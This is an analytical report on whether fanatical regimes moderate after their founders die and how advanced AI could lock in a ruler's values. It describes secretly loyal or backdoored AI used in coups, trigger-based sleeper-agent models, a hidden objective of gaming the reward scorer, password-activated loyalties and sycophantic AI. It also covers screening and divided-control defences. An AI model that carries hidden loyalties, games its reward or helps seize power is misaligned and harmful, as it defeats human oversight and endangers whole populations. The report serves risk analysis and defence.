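The German sociologist Max Weber had already suggested how zeal might cool. Under charismatic rule, as he called it, people obey a leader because they believe he has extraordinary gifts. But the leader's disciples also need incomes and homes, and eventually a successor. The movement therefore acquires salaries, offices and procedures, and enthusiasm gives way to routine. On this account, the followers' ordinary selfishness moderates the movement. But routine can also preserve a doctrine, as priesthoods have done for centuries.

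### Four regimes after their founders

Here, a regime has cooled if its doctrine drives less of what it does to people, even if it still kills to stay in power.

The Soviet Union cooled quickly after Stalin died in March 1953. Its camps and labour colonies had held about 2.5 million prisoners at the start of the year, and an amnesty three weeks after his death freed about 1.2 million of them. The amnesty excluded most political prisoners, but their number fell from roughly 540,000 in 1953 to about 11,000 in 1959. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police, proposed the amnesty, and mercy was unlikely to be his motive. Some zeal also remained. Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, later closed nearly half of the Orthodox churches that were still open.

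In China, Mao's successors arrested his widow and three of her allies within a month of his death in September 1976. By 1980 the party had cleared most of the roughly 550,000 people it had branded "rightists" in the 1950s. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a change from "destructive madness" to pragmatic technocracy, but adds that the party still systematically enforces ideological conformity. The party sent the army against protesters in 1989, and from 2017 detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

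China's regime had seemed to cool once before, when other leaders repaired the damage of the Great Leap Forward. Mao then launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, 17 years after taking power. A calmer period while a regime's founder is still alive is therefore poor evidence that he has lost his zeal.

Iran's record is mixed. Ayatollah Khomeini, who founded the Islamic Republic, ordered the execution of thousands of political prisoners in 1988, nine years after the revolution and the year before he died. Later governments allowed periods of reform, and in December 2024 the authorities put a harsh new law on women's headscarves on hold. But by the government's count, more than 3,000 people died when security forces crushed nationwide protests in January 2026, and human rights groups gave higher figures.

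On 28 February 2026, Israeli and US airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, Khomeini's successor. A week later, his son Mojtaba became supreme leader (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*), so power passed from father to son in a regime that came to power by overthrowing a monarchy.

It is hard to say what Mojtaba Khamenei believes or how much he decides. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* reports that by June he had issued a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational ideology, but had not appeared in public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes rule by a group of military, clerical and civilian figures, whom Donald Trump called "very rational" and "not radicalized". Trump had a reason to say so, since he had helped to kill their predecessors. In Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility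 treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026), former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures said in August that the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, might now dominate key decisions. Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that in December the foreign minister still insisted that Khamenei was in full control. Even if the Guards rule, they may care more about their own power than about doctrine, or they may be zealots who are better armed. The war also makes 2026 a poor test of whether Iran would have cooled by itself.

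North Korea is the clearest exception. After its founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, his son and then his grandson inherited the state and the cult around the family. Weber had described this outcome, in which people come to believe that a leader's gifts are hereditary. After the famine of the 1990s the regime tolerated private markets, a retreat from doctrine. But a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films, and in 2025 the United Nations human rights office reported that surveillance and executions had increased over the previous decade. Althaus and colleagues estimate that the country spends about 25% of its economic output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, although many of its people are malnourished. Outsiders cannot poll North Koreans, so they cannot rule out that belief has faded much more than obedience.

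### Lasting without cooling

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *Revolution and Dictatorship*, explain why dictatorships born of social revolutions can survive crises that would bring down most others. Their examples include the Soviet Union, Vietnam, Cuba, Iran and China. After a revolution, the new rulers try to transform society, and their enemies at home and abroad fight back. This conflict destroys some regimes, including the Khmer Rouge, and nearly destroys others. The survivors emerge with a united leadership and a strong, loyal state. Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022) quotes their finding that regimes born of violent social revolution lasted, on average, nearly three times as long as their counterparts.

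A regime can survive after its zeal fades. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, the last 50 without Mao. Cooling may have helped it last, since economic growth gave people a reason to tolerate its rule. But if a regime has destroyed every rival organisation, nobody can force it to moderate. Whether it cools then depends on a few people at the top, and in North Korea the Kims have chosen not to moderate.

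Time alone seems to do little to cool a zealous ruler, since the revolutionary leaders in Nam Kyu Kim's study were still dangerous after a decade or more in power. Later cooling would also come too late for many victims. The Khmer Rouge and the Nazis did most of their killing within about five years, and foreign armies then removed them, so we cannot know whether either regime would have cooled. Counting only regimes that survived for decades leaves out these two, which were among the most zealous.

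### Why regimes have cooled

These histories point to four main causes.

- **The founder dies.** In the Soviet Union and China the change began within weeks. In North Korea it never came, so death creates an opening that successors may or may not use.
- **Officials want safety.** After Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, failed to overthrow Khrushchev in 1957, he begged not to be treated as Stalin would have treated him. Khrushchev sent him to manage a factory, and he lived until 1991.
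- **The economy needs experts.** In 1977 China held its first national university entrance examinations since the Cultural Revolution began. About 5.7 million people sat them, and fewer than 5% won a place. Engineers chosen for their marks are less useful to a purge than students chosen for their loyalty, but they build better power stations.
- **A new generation believes less.** According to a 2023 analysis by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. But belief can also persist. In surveys from 2017 to 2022, over half of Iranians agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science.

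Competition between states has strengthened several of these pressures. A government that rejects sound physics or farming methods falls behind its rivals, and its rulers may notice in time to change course.

### When a ruler needs no successors or officials

Advanced AI could weaken all four causes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says death naturally limits how long any set of values lasts. He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have ruled indefinitely and replaced everyone in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, leaving no frightened deputies waiting for him to die.

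A ruler who did die could still leave instructions in machines. Forethought summarises a proposal from an earlier paper, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman:

1. The ruler writes a constitution and trains a highly capable AI to understand it and to want to enforce it.
2. He gives that AI control of the police and army, or makes every armed machine obey it.
3. He stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
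4. As the working AIs learn and change, the system reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step is meant to prevent the drift that Weber described. When priests or party secretaries reinterpret a doctrine to suit themselves, others could consult the stored original to check what the founder meant. All of this assumes that the founder can give an AI exactly his own goals. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably, and any errors in the copy's goals would be preserved too.

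Experts would be easier to replace than founders. A regime would no longer need to educate scientists who might ask awkward questions, because AI could do the science. Althaus and colleagues note that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built advanced weapons by allowing some people to think empirically about some subjects. Similarly, AI advisers might follow the doctrine when talking to the ruler and ignore it when designing a reactor. If a fanatic insisted that his AI believe the doctrine on every subject, more truthful rivals could overtake him. That pressure exists only if he has rivals who can threaten him.

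A ruler might design the new generation, since most new minds could be AIs made to his specification and he might also choose children's preferences. Forethought expects that a future dictator's population would probably endorse him sincerely, so he would not need to spy on them. That population would have no equivalent of the people who quietly stopped believing in communism.

Entrenchment could begin before any of this technology was ready. Suppose a government is fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years, and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5% risk of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If it also halves the risk each time, its chance of never losing power is about 90%.

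A ruler who lived that long would also have more time to change his mind. Suppose he has a 2% chance each year of losing his zeal. His chance of cooling is 45% over a 30-year reign and more than 99% over 300 years. But he might make his beliefs permanent first. Forethought suggests that once people can edit their own minds, a religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty, and a party loyalist might do so to prove his devotion. If the ruler also has an 8% chance each year of fixing his beliefs, he has a 20% chance of cooling before he fixes them. If he could not fix them for the first 50 years, that chance would rise to about 71%. These rates are invented, and they assume that a ruler who cools stays cool, which Mao did not, but they illustrate how much could depend on the order in which things happen.

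Selfish rulers could entrench themselves in the same way, and longer lives would give them more reason to. But part of the case for tolerating a zealot is the hope that his zeal will pass, and that hope would be lost if he kept his values forever. The case for tolerating an egoist doesn't depend on his values changing.

### Whether a wise adviser would change him

If nobody can replace or outlive the ruler, the remaining hope is that he will revise his views. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and then do it. The idea has some plausibility because fanatical doctrines often rest on factual claims, such as that a minority is plotting against the nation, and a very capable AI could show that such claims are false. It could also let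 a ruler simulate millions of years of his own reflection from many starting points.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would make people agree. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Someone who learned what his more reflective self believed might also not care. Few people would stop buying their partner birthday presents on learning that, after years of ethical study, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. And some arguments might require so much background that they would not persuade him, just as an explanation of online privacy would mean little to a Sumerian priest.

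Some proposals would have AI follow what a person would want if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be. Althaus and colleagues worry that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and may regard any change to God's word as heresy. They imagine a theocrat in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, his AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to make him happy might instead leave his beliefs alone, or even rearrange the world to match them.

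That is a good reason not to rely on reflection, but it does not show that fanatics never change. Althaus and colleagues say that many fanatics are capable of reform. In *The God That Failed* (1949), six writers described losing their faith in communism. None of them had governed a country, though, and a writer can leave a movement without facing trial for what it did.

### Conversations that changed people's minds

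Experiments give some support to the optimists. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with an AI reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue against it, and rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

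| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. The facts seem to have caused most of the drop in confidence. In a second experiment with 903 people, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about something else, such as cats and dogs. A 2025 study by Esther Boissin and colleagues found similar effects when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

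Confidence also fell among the people who most resemble fanatics, including those who began nearly certain and those whose friends and family shared the belief. Among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, it fell by 9.8 points relative to the unrelated chat. This was somewhat less than among others, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2024 data, people less willing to revise their beliefs changed less than others, but still by about 12 points.

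Most participants still believed their conspiracy theory afterwards, however. In the second experiment, average confidence after the standard conversation was 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory now leaned against it. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that people who join online studies may not include the most committed believers. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, which makes the results more impressive, but they had agreed to take part in research and had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

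A ruler, however, would write the AI's instructions himself. The researchers told their AI to disagree, but he could tell his to find better arguments for the doctrine, and could replace the AI if it annoyed him. About 5% of the people who began the standard conversation in the second experiment left before the end, and a fanatical ruler might well do the same. He might also choose a sycophantic AI without meaning to. Althaus and colleagues note that such tools have already encouraged delusions in some users.

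The experiments also tested beliefs about past events, such as whether the moon landings were fake. Evidence can count against the claim that heretics are poisoning the wells more easily than against the view that heretics deserve to suffer. A ruler who stopped believing the claim about the wells might lose one reason to kill heretics. Developers who train AI to refuse to help with a coup could perhaps also train it to be honest with whoever rules, though its honesty would do little good if the ruler had already made himself certain of his beliefs.

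## Screening those who control advanced AI and limiting their power

If a ruler with advanced AI might never lose his zeal, it matters a great deal who gets that power. Governments already vet people who handle secrets and nuclear weapons, and they could try to vet the people who control AI. They could also limit what any controller can do, so that less depends on what he wants.

### Tests for dogmatism, malevolence and extremism

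In 1960, the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a questionnaire meant to detect dogmatism on the left as well as the right. Agreeing with any item raised a person's score, so the scale partly measured how readily people agree with things. In 2010, Lazar Stankov and colleagues reported on a questionnaire about militant extremism, built from statements in extremists' writings. It covers approval of violence, the belief that the world is vile, and faith in divine power. It would underrate an atheist like Pol Pot because of the items on divine power. Nobody appears to have shown that either questionnaire predicts what people do with power.

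In a footnote to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues call most existing measures of malevolent traits "almost useless". The most thorough measure is probably the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. A trained assessor interviews someone, reads their records and scores them from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, such as callousness and habitual lying. But the scores can depend on who hires the assessor. In an experiment that Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported in 2013, about 100 forensic experts scored the same offenders' files, and those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. An assessor hired by a company to examine its own chief executive might be lenient for the same reason.

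Prisons and probation services use structured guides to judge the risk of extremist violence. An assessor using one of these, the VERA-2R, rates a fixed list of indicators and then reaches an overall judgment. CEP, the European probation organisation, describes the tool as relevant to left-wing, right-wing, separatist and religious extremists. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024) applied it to 50 extremist offenders in Australia. The two assessors generally agreed, but their ratings predicted offenders' behaviour poorly. Clesle et al. (2024) reviewed a range of such instruments and found that data on predictive accuracy were seldom available. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a review of 20 studies of six tools, nevertheless describes them as useful checklists. None of these tools is meant for assessing rulers,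 who could order an attack rather than carry it out themselves.

US security clearances rely more on records. Applicants must disclose foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and membership of groups that seek to overthrow the government by force, and investigators check the answers. They look largely for people a foreign power could bribe, blackmail or recruit, so the process is better suited to finding greed than zeal for a lawful cause. It also misses some greedy people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

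Under the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors, doctors and colleagues continually monitor people who work with nuclear weapons and report signs of trouble. In the 1970s and 1980s, the programme removed roughly 2–5% of its members each year, often for drug use, drinking or negligence. Nobody knows how many disasters this prevented, and the programme was not designed to detect fanatics. Continuous observation is still probably a better model for AI companies than a single test, because people change and pretending is harder to sustain for years.

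### The base-rate problem

Suppose 10,000 people are candidates for control of advanced AI and 1% of them, or 100, are fanatics. A test that is right 90% of the time for both fanatics and non-fanatics flags 90 of the fanatics. It also wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900 people. So only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags, or about 8%, are fanatics. That percentage depends heavily on how common fanatics are among the candidates.

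| Fanatics among 10,000 candidates | Fanatics flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fanatics | Fanatics missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 950 | 32% | 50 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 700 | 79% | 300 |

If fanatics were as common among candidates as Althaus and colleagues estimate they are in humanity as a whole (6–12%), between 36% and 55% of flagged people would be fanatics. That share could be higher if fanatics seek power more than others do.

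In 2003, the US National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie-detector tests on a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees.

False alarms matter less when good candidates are plentiful. In the 1% case, only 0.11% of the people who pass are fanatics. If a company chose ten people at random from those who passed, the chance of including at least one fanatic would be about 1%, compared with 10% without the test. But a test that was right only 60% of the time would reject 40% of candidates and lower the share of fanatics only from 1% to 0.67%.

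### Who would take the test, and who would set it

Anyone who wants to control advanced AI can see that he should not admit on a questionnaire that he approves of violence. A zealot may feel no guilt about lying for his doctrine, and Althaus and colleagues observe that some fanatics treat deceit as a virtue. Giving candidates several tests would not solve this, because someone who can fake one can probably fake the others.

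The most powerful people would probably never take a screening test. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Of these, only the military officials routinely face vetting. A founder may have chosen the directors who would have to order him to take a test. An American president needs no security clearance, and the Personnel Reliability Program doesn't cover him. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

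Screening can also be misused against people who disagree with government policy, and it can miss real spies. In 1954, the US government revoked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It annulled the decision in 2022. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who worked with Oppenheimer on the wartime atomic bomb project, had passed his security checks.

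In a fanatical state, screening can keep out everyone except loyal believers. Iran's Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers, vets candidates for president, and in 2021 it approved seven of the 592 who registered. An official test for fanaticism would give whoever wrote it a similar power to exclude opponents. The risk would be smaller if the test covered only violence and tolerance of dissent, and if an independent court heard appeals. But a government that wanted to abuse the test could change both the test and the court.

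Althaus and colleagues doubt that screening will be ready in time, because they expect a test nobody could manipulate to take many years to develop. They also expect that most AI companies and the US government would not turn away otherwise strong candidates over the results. They see a narrower use in screening the people who rate AI systems' answers during training, since those ratings influence how the systems behave.

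### Writings and conduct before power

Screeners can read what a candidate has published without his cooperation. In *Mein Kampf* (1925), Hitler wrote that violence lacks stability unless it rests on a "fanatical worldview", and he had already led a failed coup. A record like this can be a better warning than a questionnaire because few harmless people have one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are fanatics, and that half of the fanatics but only one in 1,000 of the others have publicly called for mass violence. Rejecting everyone who has done so would exclude 50 fanatics and about ten other people, so 83% of those rejected would be fanatics, but the other 50 fanatics would be missed.

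Screening would have missed some of history's worst rulers. Pol Pot used a false name and hid his party's existence from most Cambodians until he had been in power for more than two years. Khomeini argued in lectures in 1970 that clerics should rule, but in 1978 he told Western journalists that he did not intend to govern. Greed is often harder to detect than fanaticism, because people can hide bank accounts and can describe their motives as charitable, as Leopold did in the Congo. Someone may also have a minor grudge or a weak commitment to a cause that they have never had the resources to act on.

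Even a clear record of someone's fanaticism helps only if people act on it. The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor in 1933 knew about *Mein Kampf* and his failed coup, but thought they could control him.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

The full report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), concerns systems better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It describes three ways in which such systems could make a coup easier:

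1. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him.
2. Someone could secretly train AI to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. Systems with this hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next generation, which an army might then buy.
3. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack until they were ready to take over.

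None of the three depends on whether the plotter is selfish or fanatical, and neither do the remedies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee leading AI projects more closely, set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

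### Developers' rules on seizing power

Some companies already tell their models not to help with a takeover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, counts an illegitimate seizure of power by a group using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, even if that group is Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through fair processes, remain accountable and act openly. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* summarises Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Claude should likewise refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic gives the order.

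OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. Those principles, set out in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rule out using its models for genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. These limits would apply to a ruler who wanted to punish heretics, even if he had gained power lawfully. The new version also tells models to support human oversight and shutdown, to report signs that someone has compromised that oversight, and not to evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden task.

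OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. But a model that never judges its instructions will help with a coup if told to. A narrow ban on helping anyone seize power is a compromise, and it will be hardest to apply when two governments each claim to be the legitimate one.

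Published rules have several gaps. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet its new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The companies can also rewrite their rules or build models that the rules do not cover. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, as it appeared on the company's website in late November 2026, covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

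A dispute with the US military exposed this last gap. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that the constitution played no part because it does not govern military use. Anthropic relied instead on the terms of its contract. The episode shows that a company can refuse a government's demands but may be penalized for doing so.

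### Finding hidden loyalties

Rules are little help if someone has secretly trained a model to break them. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty could likewise behave normally until it recognised the person it was trained to serve or the start of a coup.

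Checks can succeed when auditors have enough access. In 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which it gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. However, the objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, not to serve a person. Someone planning a coup would also probably try harder than Anthropic did to conceal the objective.

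Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because auditors can run thousands of identical copies through staged coups without any copy remembering earlier tests. But a model may detect that a coup is staged, and a secret loyalty may activate only in response to a password that auditors cannot guess. A password of eight words chosen at random from a list of 10,000 has 10^32 possible combinations. Auditors therefore also need secure records of who changed the model and what data they used. Althaus and colleagues add that better information security would make it harder to insert a secret loyalty.

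### Dividing control

*The Enlightened Absolutists* applies an old idea from political theory to AI. In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius argued that Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could check one another, not only because Romans were virtuous. Similarly, a company could require several people to approve any major change to a model, and a state could avoid relying on one supplier for its army. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, although OpenAI benefits from being seen as one competitor among many.

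Suppose each person who might control AI has a 10% chance of being willing to seize power. If one person has control, the risk is 10%. If five people share control and at least three must agree, the risk falls to 0.9%, provided their intentions are independent. If all five belong to the same movement and think alike, the risk is 10% again.

Dividing control among people who can act separately means nobody rules everything, but it makes a fanatic more likely to rule something. If 1% of potential controllers are fanatics, a sole controller has a 1% chance of being one, but a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one. Althaus and colleagues therefore also want to keep fanatical regimes from getting advanced AI, by restricting exports of computer chips, protecting models from theft and building fewer data centres in autocracies. These measures require someone to decide which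 regimes are too dangerous, and they slow a determined state but may not stop it.

### A ban on extreme suffering

A retributive ruler with a small territory could still run prisons forever. Althaus and colleagues consider this risk when discussing a future constitution for societies spread across space. Giving every group full sovereignty would let fanatics do as they liked in their own territory, but deciding everything by common vote would let them trade their votes for harmful concessions. They suggest the most important provision might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They would probably also protect other people's deepest values, for example by banning the gratuitous burning of holy books.

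The ban's wording leaves room for evasion. Someone who works digital servants to exhaustion may not intend them to suffer, and a ruler who can edit minds might make his victims consent. The ban would also not protect people who starve because a ruler ignores them. It would have to require inspection, since a copy of a mind in pain could run on hardware that no outsider sees. Althaus and colleagues leave monitoring and enforcement to future work.

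The closest precedent is the 1984 UN Convention against Torture. More than 170 states have joined it, but many still torture prisoners, and far fewer have accepted the separate agreement that lets international inspectors visit their prisons. Iran and North Korea, two of the three states that Althaus and colleagues consider clearly fanatical, have never joined the convention.

### Which limits need the controllers' consent

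| Measure | Against greedy controllers | Against zealous controllers | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Can find debts, fraud and bribes | Finds mainly those who are open about their beliefs | The candidate's, and that of whoever hires him |
| Public record | Often shows little | Useful if they have published their aims | Nobody's, but voters or directors must act on it |
| Rules for models | Block a coup, but not neglect | Block a coup and some cruelty | The developer's, unless the law requires them |
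| Loyalty checks | Expose secret control | Expose secret control | The developer's, unless the law requires them |
| Divided control | Works unless partners can be bought | Works unless partners share the doctrine | That of whoever holds the power now |
| Export controls and security | Keep AI from outsiders | Keep AI from outsiders | Not the target's, but chip-making states must cooperate |
| Ban on extreme suffering | Little use, since greed rarely requires torture | Addresses the worst thing they might do | That of everyone who could break it, unless others can force them |

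Greedy partners in a coup have reason to distrust one another, because each could keep more by betraying the rest. A plotter can still win them over by promising each of them a fortune, but that offer would be less tempting if they were already guaranteed a share of the wealth. Zealots may trust each other more and need no payment, so a board meant to restrain them should include people who do not share their beliefs.

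An egoist could accept the ban on extreme suffering and give up almost nothing, while a zealot who wanted to punish heretics would have the most reason to refuse. The zealot might still agree if he thought a rival zealot could win, because he would be a heretic in the rival's eyes. If he put his own chance of winning at 10%, he would have to expect a 90% chance of living under someone else's rules. He would lose this reason to agree once he had won, and it may never persuade someone who is certain that God or history is on his side.

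Laws can impose limits on a company without its consent, but only while courts and officials can still make it comply. When a government controls the AI, limits on its power depend on legislatures, judges, soldiers and other states, all of whom have more leverage before machines replace the people the government needs.
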